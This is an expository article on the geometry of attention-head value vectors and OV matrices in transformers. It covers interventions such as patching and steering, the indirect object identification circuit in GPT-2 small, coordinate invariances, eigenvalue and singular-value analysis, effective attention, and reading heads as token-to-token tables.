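# Value vectors in attention heads: what their geometry shows about information moved between tokens

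## How an attention head moves information

A value vector is the short list of numbers that an attention head carries from one position in a text to another. Attention heads are the only components of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, that move information between positions. Each head sets how much weight to give every earlier position and, separately, what information to take from it. The weights are easy to plot, and many researchers interpret models by reading these plots directly. The information a head takes is harder to see. It depends on the geometry of the value vectors, which includes their lengths, their directions, and the directions in the model's internal state that the head cannot pick up.

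### From tokens to predictions

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token in the embedding matrix W_E, and this vector is the starting state for that token's position. The layers then update this state. Attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, bring in information from other positions. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately.

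Every layer adds its result to the vector it read. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at each position the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself. It may have hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The symbol x_j stands for the residual stream at position j.

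After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model draws its next token from those probabilities.

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum, and so are the logits (leaving aside a last rescaling step). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum of one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a single head added to the score of "Paris". This figure covers only the head's direct effect, not the effect its output has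 by changing the input of later layers.

### The head equation

Two of a head's four matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, produce the attention weights. For a destination position i, the model computes a query x_i W_Q, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key x_j W_K. The attention score is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over these positions turns the scores into attention weights a_ij, which lie between zero and one and sum to one. Positions after i get no weight, since the model has to predict the tokens there. The head uses queries and keys only in this dot product, so one can merge their matrices into a single QK matrix, W_Q times the transpose of W_K.

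The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O handle the content. W_V compresses x_j into the value vector v_j = x_j W_V, which often has 64 or 128 coordinates. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and W_O expands the average back to the full width of the residual stream. The output of the head at position i is then

h_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

The product M = W_V W_O is the OV matrix. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) calls x_j M the projected value vector, which is the value vector after W_O has mapped it back into residual-stream coordinates.

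This equation and all formulas below treat vectors as rows and multiply them by matrices on the right. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they write the same product as W_O W_V, with the vector on its right. The map is identical, but its matrix is transposed, which matters when comparing rows or singular vectors across papers. In the row form, the left side of M corresponds to what the head reads and the right side to what it writes.

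Most current models normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, so x_j in the equation is the normalised vector for these models. This step is not strictly linear, because its scaling factor depends on the vector itself. Ferrando and colleagues explain that one can treat the factor as a constant for a given input and fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. Some models also add a fixed bias to every value vector. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that, because attention weights sum to one, these biases contribute the same constant to the output wherever the head attends.

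The equation describes one head, and a layer has many. The usual textbook description does not make it obvious that they act independently, because it joins the averaged value vectors of all heads end to end and multiplies this long vector by one large output matrix. Write y_1, y_2 and so on for the averaged value vectors, and cut the large matrix into horizontal blocks, one for each head. Multiplying a row vector by a stack of blocks is the same as multiplying each piece by its own block and adding up:

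[y_1, y_2, …] W_O = y_1 W_O(1) + y_2 W_O(2) + …

Each head's term contains nothing from the other heads in its layer. Elhage and colleagues note that software joins the heads' vectors before multiplying them because one large multiplication runs faster. Terms from heads in later layers can contain information from earlier heads, since later heads read a residual stream to which the earlier ones have already added.

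### A worked example

In a small example, the residual stream has three coordinates and the text has two tokens, with x_1 = (1,0,2) and x_2 = (0,1,5). The head's W_V keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third, which gives the value vectors v_1 = (1,0) and v_2 = (0,1). Its W_O maps any pair (a,b) to (0,a,b). At position 2, the attention weights are 0.7 on position 1 and 0.3 on position 2.

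The weighted average of the value vectors is 0.7 × (1,0) + 0.3 × (0,1) = (0.7, 0.3), and W_O maps this to the output (0, 0.7, 0.3). Applying W_O before averaging gives the same output. The OV matrix M has rows (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0), so the projected value vectors are x_1 M = (0,1,0) and x_2 M = (0,0,1), and their weighted average is (0, 0.7, 0.3).

The 0.3 in the output's third coordinate comes from the second coordinate of x_2, which W_O moves to the third. The head does not move the inputs' own third coordinates, 2 and 5. If the 2 were 2,000 and the attention weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, the output would still be (0, 0.7, 0.3). The third coordinate axis is this head's unread subspace, the set of directions that W_V sends to zero. After the head adds its output, the residual stream at position 2 is (0, 1.7, 5.3), where the 5.3 is the head's 0.3 added to the 5 that was already at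 that position.

### Where the head reads and what it carries

For a whole text, let X be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors, and let A be the matrix of attention weights. The head's output at all positions is then A X M. Multiplying by A on the left mixes positions, while multiplying by M on the right applies the same transformation to every position's vector. The two multiplications can be done in either order. In the example, mixing first gives (0.7, 0.3, 2.9), and M then discards the 2.9 and returns (0, 0.7, 0.3) as before. Elhage and colleagues conclude that which tokens a head moves information from is "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it.

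The attention weights and value vectors are separable, but both depend on the same residual stream, and W_K may well read a direction that W_V drops. Suppose that raising the third coordinate of x_1 shifts the attention weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8. The output becomes (0, 0.2, 0.8), although neither value vector has changed. A head's output can therefore depend on information that W_V drops, and an experimenter who alters the residual stream and observes only the output will not know whether the attention weights or the value vectors produced the change.

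Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment, frozen attention, that separates the effect of the values from that of the attention weights. The model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights held fixed. A change to the input of the second run can affect a head's output only through the values. In a model with attention layers but no MLPs, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, apart from normalisation. MLPs break that linearity, but the path through each head stays linear.

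In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call freezing attention a standard approach and use it to draw graphs of the computation inside a small 18-layer language model. They note that the graphs account for the information that flows from one position to another but don't explain why the model moved it.

How much this omission matters depends on the prompt. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". With attention frozen, the graph correctly shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" token to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token rather than another. The researchers write that on many prompts this question is the crux of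 the computation. They therefore also decompose the attention scores, which is possible because a score, before the softmax, is linear in the residual stream at each of its two positions.

### Ways of intervening

Freezing attention is one of a handful of interventions that researchers make inside a running model, usually in combination.

Ablation means setting a component or a direction to zero or to its average and observing what changes. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and suspect that later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a kind of fixed offset. Setting a head's output to its average over many similar sentences removes what varies between them, such as which name the head is writing, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is writing a name.

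Activation patching replaces an internal vector, or part of one, with its counterpart from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model then runs on the Colosseum sentence again, with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer such paired prompts to ablation. Ablating an activation in the Colosseum sentence also destroys whatever it encoded about the text being English or a statement of fact, whereas patching changes only what differs between the prompts.

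Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state, or scales a direction already present up or down, to change the model's behaviour. In the Aunt Sally case, Kamath and colleagues scaled down a direction they had labelled "name of aunt/uncle" on the "Sally" token, but only where a selected set of heads computes its attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. This intervention acted on which source tokens the heads attend to. Steering can also act on the content a head moves. In the three-coordinate head, with the attention weights frozen, adding (1,0,0) to x_1 changes the output by (0, 0.7, 0), and adding (0,0,1) changes nothing.

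### A test case: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about individual heads comes from one small task. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues introduced it to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

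Over 100,000 generated sentences from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. This figure is probably lower because of how the answers were scored, since a third word can score higher than both names.

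A three-step procedure solves IOI: find the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the model's answer to 26 heads. The three main types of head roughly correspond to these steps.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal about where the earlier occurrence stands.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where the model must produce the answer. They attend to the second "John" and write information that lowers the attention of later heads to both occurrences of that name. There are four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second the head.
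- Name mover heads, chiefly 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, also act at the end. They attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output, which makes them an instance of copying heads.

In this chain, the output of the duplicate token heads reaches the S-inhibition heads mainly through the S-inhibition heads' values. The S-inhibition heads then influence the name movers' queries, which changes where the name movers attend. Freezing the name movers' attention would block this second effect entirely, and an experimenter who looked only at values would miss it.

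### Why attention weights are not enough

The effect of an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies. If x_1 in the three-coordinate example were (0.01,0,2) instead of (1,0,2), with the same weights, position 1 would still receive 70% of the attention, but the output would be (0, 0.007, 0.3), and nearly all of it would come from position 2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point by rewriting attention as a weighted sum of transformed vectors, in which longer vectors contribute more.

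Elhage and colleagues observed that a head sometimes attends to a particular token by default when nothing in the text matches its query, and that this token's value vector is small. Such tokens, usually the first in the text, are now called attention sinks. Cunningham and Cirone plot two randomly selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Both place a large share of their attention on the first token, but that token contributes very little to the output.

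What a head writes depends on the directions of the value vectors as well as their lengths. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two value vectors, (1,0) and (−1,0), they cancel and the head writes nothing, even though its attention plot looks normal.

In their IOI study of a real model, Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the name they attend to. Attention plots would not distinguish these negative name movers from ordinary ones, because the difference lies entirely in W_V and W_O.

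The S-inhibition heads place on average 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They carry the name from there to some extent, but by that layer the residual stream at that token also contains what earlier heads have written into it, including the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by patching the outputs of the duplicate token heads and of a related group, the induction heads. They compared the effects with that of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, which shrinks the gap between the logits. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal shrank the gap by at least 88% as much, and outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position by less than 8% as much. These earlier heads therefore pass along mostly a location, but the S-inhibition heads' attention weights don't show whether the information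 is a location or a name.

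## What the value matrix can and cannot carry

We can answer some questions about what a head can move from the shapes of W_V and W_O, without running the model. Other questions have no unique answer, because different matrices or different attention weights can produce exactly the same output.

### Rank and the unread subspace

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and a value vector has 64, so W_V has 768 rows and 64 columns. Its rank, the number of independent directions it preserves, cannot exceed 64. The head's unread subspace therefore has at least 704 dimensions. Two residual stream vectors that differ only within that subspace have the same value vector.

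The OV matrix M is 768 by 768, but its rank cannot exceed 64. Whatever the head attends to, its output is a combination of the 64 rows of W_O, so it stays inside a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call the value vector a bottleneck for this reason. To move more information from one position to another, a model has to use a second head with the same attention pattern, which they say models sometimes do.

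If a head's value matrix does not read a direction, other parts of the model still can. The head's own keys may read it, and so may the other heads in the layer. With 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, a layer of GPT-2 small could in principle read 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, though the heads may overlap in what they read. The MLP at the source position can also read the direction and write its content into one that a later head reads. Unread directions make some activation patches misleading, because a patch can turn information in an unread direction into a change along a direction the value matrix reads.

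Rank doesn't measure how strongly a head reads the remaining directions. A direction that W_V shrinks by a factor of a million counts towards the rank as much as one it keeps at full strength. The length of the value vector that each direction produces isn't a reliable measure of that strength either, because it depends on an arbitrary choice.

### A free choice of coordinates

Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix R, replace W_V by W_V R, and replace W_O by R⁻¹ W_O. The OV matrix stays the same:

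(W_V R)(R⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O = M

The attention weights don't involve W_V or W_O, so the head's output also stays the same on every text. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_V W_O can be identified from what the head does. If M has its full rank of 64, any other pair of matrices with the same shapes and the same product M differs from the original pair only by some R.

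In the three-coordinate example, the value vectors v_1 = (1,0) and v_2 = (0,1) have equal length and are perpendicular. Multiplying each on the right by the matrix R with rows (10,0) and (1,1) gives (10,0) and (1,1). The first is now about seven times as long as the second, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The new output matrix R⁻¹ W_O has rows (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 1). With the same attention weights, 0.7 and 0.3, the average value vector is (7.3, 0.3), which the new output matrix maps to (0, 0.7, 0.3), as before. The projected value vectors are still (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

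A researcher who compared the raw value vectors would conclude that position 1 holds a much stronger signal in one version of this head, and that the two positions hold equal signals in the other. Single coordinates mean even less. Elhage and colleagues say it doesn't make sense to look for "neurons" in a value vector, since nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. If R is a rotation, it preserves lengths and angles, but nothing guarantees that a trained model's coordinates differ from some natural choice only by a rotation.

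Projected value vectors do not depend on R, and we can measure them in the 64 value coordinates. The squared length of v W_O equals v G vᵀ, where G = W_O W_Oᵀ is a 64-by-64 matrix that changes with R so that the length stays the same. The unread subspace does not depend on R either, because W_V R sends a vector to zero exactly when W_V does.

The coordinates of a trained head come partly from its random starting weights. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) discuss the simplest case, a product of two 2-by-2 matrices trained in infinitely small steps, in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. Three quantities keep their initial values throughout training, whatever the data. One is the squared length of the first column of one factor minus that of the corresponding column of the other. Real training takes finite steps, so these quantities can be conserved only approximately,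 but the result suggests that the split between W_V and W_O partly reflects how training began.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how measuring the factors of such a product separately can mislead. Kim multiplied each head's query matrix by a number and divided its key matrix by the same number, which leaves all predictions unchanged. W_V and W_O can be rescaled in the same way. Kim then ranked heads by the size of their gradients, a common way to decide which ones to remove. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, on an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, Kim used this ranking to remove 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions, and four of the 22 differed. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about chance.

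Kim found only a mild imbalance between the paired matrices in eight public models before any deliberate rescaling. Factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to even them out, which is somewhat reassuring for comparisons of raw lengths across heads. But a single factor per pair corrects only the overall scale, and R can also stretch some of the 64 coordinates relative to others.

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one W_V but keep separate output matrices. Heads with separate value matrices could each have their own change of coordinates R, but heads in a group must share one. *FPTQuant* (2025) describes applying a single R to the shared W_V and putting the same R⁻¹ in front of each query head's W_O. Raw value vectors are comparable within a group because the heads use the same vectors. These heads also share an unread subspace. If GPT-2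 small shared each W_V among four heads, a layer would have only three value matrices and could read at most 192 of its 768 dimensions.

Engineers use this freedom when they quantise a model, or store its numbers with fewer bits. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns a rotation for each shared value head that makes the numbers easier to round. It leaves queries and keys alone because many models rotate them according to position, and few changes of coordinates are compatible with that. Two copies of the same model can therefore have different raw value vectors. Their outputs may also differ slightly because of rounding. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that an algebraically exact change of coordinates can alter results once a computer rounds the new matrices to its storage format.

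### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

Since M is the same for every R, researchers can study M on its own. Two standard decompositions break M into directions, and researchers can use them to answer different questions.

An eigenvector e of M is a direction that the head maps to a multiple of itself, so that e M = λe for some number λ, the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the head adds the same direction at the destination that it read at the source, which is why Elhage and colleagues use positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. If λ is negative, the head writes the opposite direction.

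The singular value decomposition doesn't require the output to resemble the input. It writes the map as a sum of at most 64 terms:

x M = Σ_k σ_k (x · r_k) w_k

Here r_k is a read direction, w_k is the matching write direction, and the singular value σ_k is the strength of the connection. All these directions have length one. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions. The first read direction is the input of length one that gives the longest output. In GPT-2 small, at least 704 of the 768 singular values are zero. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) suggests that this lets a head leave the residual stream unchanged when no update is needed.

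In the running example, the eigenvalues and singular values give very different pictures of the head, which maps (a,b,c) to (0,a,b). Applying this map three times gives zero for any input, so all three eigenvalues are zero, and someone looking only at them might think the head does nothing. Its singular values are 1, 1 and 0. The head reads the first coordinate and writes it to the second, and reads the second and writes it to the third, without changing the size of either. Because the two nonzero singular values are equal, rotating the two read directions within their plane and applying the same rotation to the write directions gives an equally valid decomposition.

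Different changes of coordinates preserve the two sets of numbers.

| Change | Eigenvalues of M | Singular values of M |
|---|---|---|
| Any R between W_V and W_O | same | same |
| Rotating the residual stream | same | same |
| Stretching the residual stream | same | can change |
| Rotating only what the head writes | can change | same |

For the second and third rows, let B be the matrix that changes the coordinates of the residual stream. In the new coordinates, the head's map is B⁻¹ M B, which always has the same eigenvalues as M. Its singular values are guaranteed to match those of M only if B is a rotation, because singular values compare lengths, which stretching alters. In the example, measuring the first coordinate in units a tenth as large changes the singular values to 1, 0.1 and 0, while the eigenvalues stay at zero. For the last row, suppose we rotate only the output, so that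 (0,a,b) becomes (a,b,0). The singular values are still 1, 1 and 0, but the eigenvalues are now 1, 1 and 0 as well. Eigenvalues make sense only when input and output share coordinates, as they do for a head that reads from and writes to one residual stream.

Confusing eigenvalues with singular values can cause errors in software. Swapping the factors of a product doesn't change its non-zero eigenvalues, so one can compute those of the 768-by-768 matrix W_V W_O much faster from the 64-by-64 matrix W_O W_V. But swapping the factors can change the singular values. In the example, W_O W_V has rows (0,1) and (0,0), with singular values 1 and 0, while M has 1, 1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues published a correction for a mistake of this kind. Their library had used the shortcut to compute a matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so one diagram understated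 how much the heads of a two-layer model build on each other's output.

Another weakness of eigenvectors is that they need not be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still send some inputs in a mostly opposite direction. For example, the matrix with rows (1,10) and (0,2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet it maps the row vector (1,−1) to (1,8), which points mostly against the input. Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, but a pair of them may still not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

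### Normalisation and biases

So far x has been the vector that the head receives after normalisation. In GPT-2, layer normalisation takes the raw residual-stream vector r, subtracts the average of its coordinates from each coordinate, and divides by their standard deviation s(r). It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In Molina's geometric description, the subtraction and division put every vector on a sphere, the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias moves the ellipsoid away from the origin.

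Let C be the matrix that subtracts the average and Γ the diagonal matrix of gains. With everything except the division by s(r) folded into W_V, the value vector is

v = r C Γ W_V / s(r) + c

where c collects the constant contributions of the two biases, the one in the normalisation and the one that some models add to every value vector.

Folding in the gain replaces M by Γ M, which generally changes both the eigenvalues and the singular vectors. For example, if a head has a single read direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two coordinates, and the gains are 3, 1 and 1, the folded read direction is (0.95, 0.32, 0), 27 degrees away. In a head with many read directions, the write directions usually turn as well, since the folded matrix needs a new set of perpendicular pairs. Two analyses of the same head can therefore correctly list different singular vectors, because one describes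 the input before the gain and the other the input after it. One advantage of folding is that the inputs have equal length before the gain stretches them, and singular values rank directions by the output they produce from inputs of equal length.

The division by s(r) remains, so doubling r doesn't change the normalised vector. It also means that a component in a direction the head doesn't read can change what the head carries. In the running example, the third coordinate of x_1 had no effect on the output, but x_1 was already normalised. Suppose (1,0,2) is the raw vector and normalisation divides a vector by its length. The value vector is then about (0.447, 0). If the third coordinate rises to 2,000, the value vector shrinks to about (0.0005, 0), even though W_V still drops that coordinate. To get a linear map, an experimenter has to hold both the scale and the attention weights at their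 recorded values. The scale also differs from layer to layer, so, as Elhage and colleagues note, one cannot easily compare the strength of paths that pass through different layers.

Biases also distort comparisons between value vectors. If the head in the example adds (5,0) to every value vector, v_1 and v_2 become (6,0) and (5,1), and the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 11. Since the bias only adds a constant to the head's output, researchers studying how tokens differ should leave it out.

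*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) keeps the biases in. It adds a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input and a matching row to M, which holds the head's value bias after W_O plus an equal share of the layer's output bias. This makes the whole map linear, but the singular vectors are those of the enlarged matrix, not of M. In the example with the bias of (5,0), and no output bias, the largest singular value rises from 1 to about 5.1, and its read direction lies almost entirely along the added constant. The head's strongest direction therefore mostly describes something it writes for every token. Dividing the layer's output bias equally among the heads is a convention, since that bias belongs to no single head.

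### Different attention weights, same output

The narrowness of value vectors also affects how to interpret attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long texts, a head's output doesn't determine the attention weights that produced it.

Suppose a head's value vectors have two coordinates, and four tokens have the vectors (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Attention weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give the average (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The head writes the same thing in both cases, although the two attention plots would look like opposites.

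The general argument rests on counting dimensions. For a text with n tokens, the projected value vectors are the rows of a matrix T = X M, and the output is A T, where each row of A is a set of attention weights. The rank of T is at most the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT, the Google text encoder that Brunner and colleagues studied. If n is greater than 64, the rows of T cannot all be independent, and the vectors t with t T = 0 form a space of at least n − 64 dimensions. Adding such a vector to a row of A leaves the output unchanged, but the new row must still be a set of attention weights. Its weights must sum to one, so the entries of t must sum to zero, which removes at most one more dimension. The weights also can't be negative, but a small enough multiple of t always meets this condition because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If a row puts nearly all its attention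 on one token, that multiple may have to be very small.

A researcher can record the attention weights a model used, but can't infer a token's importance from its weight alone, because the head could have produced the same output with quite different weights. This problem depends on sequence length. In a model like GPT-2, where position i can use only the first i value vectors, such alternative weights generally exist only from the 66th position on, well past the end of the IOI sentences.

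*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues considered only the values. A head must also compute its attention weights from queries and keys, and the rank of the attention score matrix is at most the key dimension, also 64. The weights determine the scores up to one constant per row, so one can check whether the head could produce a proposed alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each review. Every alternative required scores of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

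This narrows the original claim considerably but doesn't refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated their alternatives at random, and a random matrix nearly always has full rank, so the test shows only that typical alternatives are unattainable, and others may still exist. They accept that attention weights can still be non-unique.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes from each row of A the part that doesn't affect the output. The vectors t with t T = 0 form a space, and the method subtracts from each row its projection onto that space. In the four-token example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.33. Effective attention doesn't depend on R, and for BERT texts of fewer than 64 tokens it matched ordinary attention exactly. The correlation between the two fell as texts grew towards 128 tokens. In effective attention, the middle layers'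 peak on BERT's separator token disappeared.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tests effective attention on five language-understanding datasets and recommends it. On one of them, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes, typical of heads that attend to separators, appeared in 27.9% of ordinary attention maps and 11.5% of effective attention maps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier that sorted the maps had learned from ordinary attention maps, and effective attention can include negative weights and weights above one. Across the five datasets, the classification token at the start of every BERT input received about as much effective attention as ordinary attention. This corrects a suggestion by Brunner and colleagues, based on a single example, that effective attention disregards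 that token too.

Sun and Marasović argue that effective attention is the more accurate guide because only this part of the weights affects the output. That is true of the row as a whole but not of each token in it. In the four-token example, the second set of weights gave the last token 0.1, but its effective weight is 0.33, the highest of the four. The projection gives the weights with the smallest norm that would reproduce the output, and these can differ a good deal from the weights the head used. It also removes only components that have exactly zero effect, so a component that changes the output by a millionth stays in at full size. The norm-based method of *Attention is Not Only a Weight* avoids both problems by multiplying the actual weight by the length of the transformed vector. Its result for the classification token differs from that of effective attention, because it measures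 that token's contribution as small.

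## Reading a head's weights as a table of tokens

Eigenvalues and singular values describe an OV matrix in residual-stream coordinates, which have no names. But tokens enter the residual stream through the embedding matrix and leave it through the unembedding matrix, so one can translate the whole OV matrix into tokens by multiplying it by one of these on each side:

W_E M W_U

This product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t is the amount the head adds to the logit of t when it puts all its attention on a position that contains only the embedding of s. With an attention weight of 0.4, the head adds 0.4 times that amount.

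In the running example, suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat" and "dog", with embeddings x_1 = (1,0,2) and x_2 = (0,1,5), and the unembedding uses the second coordinate as the score for "cat" and the third as the score for "dog". The token table then has rows (1,0) and (0,1). Attending to "cat" raises only the score for "cat", and attending to "dog" raises only the score for "dog", so the head copies perfectly. Both eigenvalues of the table are 1, but all the eigenvalues of the head's OV matrix are zero, because the value matrix picks up each token from one coordinate and the unembedding uses a different coordinate to score it. A test for copying should therefore use the table.

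The table stays the same if we insert any invertible matrix R and its inverse between W_V and W_O. It also stays the same if we change the residual stream's coordinates, since W_E and W_U change along with M. It leaves out the last normalisation and covers only the head's direct effect on the logits.

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64. If attending to each token raised only that token's score, the table's rank would have to equal the vocabulary size. A real copying head must therefore also change the scores of other tokens, usually ones with similar vectors.

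### Skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues first read such tables in 2021, in models with one attention layer and no MLPs. The heads in these models take the embedding as direct input, so the table describes the heads almost exactly. The logits contain only the heads' terms and a direct path, W_E W_U, which depends on the current token alone. A second table, built from the QK matrix, shows how strongly each destination token attends to each source token.

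Together, the two tables give skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens where the first can be far back in the text. When "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one head made "nes" more likely, as the next part of "Knesset". Other heads handled words that are tokenised differently depending on whether a space comes before them. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, so these heads attended from "R" back to the full name and made "alph" more likely.

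The two-table form also forces errors. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how much attention "keep" gets. The head's output comes from the row for "keep", which is the same in both cases. If that row adds 4 to "mind" and 3 to "bay", an attention weight of 0.5 adds 2 and 1.5, and a weight of 0.8 adds 3.2 and 2.4. No attention weight puts "bay" ahead of "mind", so the direct path or another head has to make the distinction. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors are very common and thought the tradeoff was probably good for the model overall.

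### What counts as copying

Most heads in these models used much of their capacity for copying. Elhage and colleagues counted these heads using the table's eigenvalues, which avoided reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. An eigenvector usually has entries of both signs, so it tends to describe two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words, each raising the logits of its own members and lowering those of the other. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the entries themselves.

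A common copying score divides the sum of the table's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 1 when all of them are positive. This score can mislead because the eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so its copying score is 1, the maximum, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

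The eigenvectors here, (1,1) and (1,2), are only 18 degrees apart. The first token is (1,0), which equals 2 × (1,1) − (1,2). The table leaves (1,1) unchanged and triples (1,2), so it maps the first token to (2,2) − (3,6) = (−1,−4).

Attending to the first token still raises its probability in this table, because the second token's logit falls further, by 4. The transposed table, with rows (−1,2) and (−4,5), has the same eigenvalues, but attending to the first token now lowers its logit by 1 and raises the second's by 2, so its probability falls.

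If all the eigenvalues are positive, tokens raise their own logits on average, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on itself. That average counts a rare token as much as "the". Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal itself, and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures gave similar results in their models, but they considered none of them a fully robust definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which a token-by-token definition would miss.

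*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention head in Meta's Llama-2-7b. Token copiers usually attend to the next token to be repeated, while concept copiers usually attend to the last token of a multi-token expression. A concept copier may copy a meaning that has no row of its own in the table.

The name "copying score" also refers to other measurements. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), it is the amount a head adds to the correct token's logit when the model runs on repeated random sequences. That score depends on where the head attends, so a head whose table copies every token could still score close to zero. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still uses the older approach for small models, basing its eigenvalue analysis on the same token-to-token matrices.

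### Extending the method to full models

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed reading all the weights of a full transformer in terms of tokens. Multiplying a residual-stream vector by W_U gives a score for every token, and multiplying those scores by a right inverse of W_U recovers the vector. One can therefore describe a head as a map from token scores to token scores without losing information.

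In practice they replaced the inverse with the transpose of W_U, because a person can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top tokens from the exact inverse represent the vector poorly. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the transpose of W_U is W_E and the result is the token table again.

The direct evidence for attention heads was limited. Dar and colleagues picked a few of the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium by hand and listed the 50 highest entries of each table. Different heads linked word parts, gendered words, places or parts of speech. These examples show that some tables are readable, but not how many.

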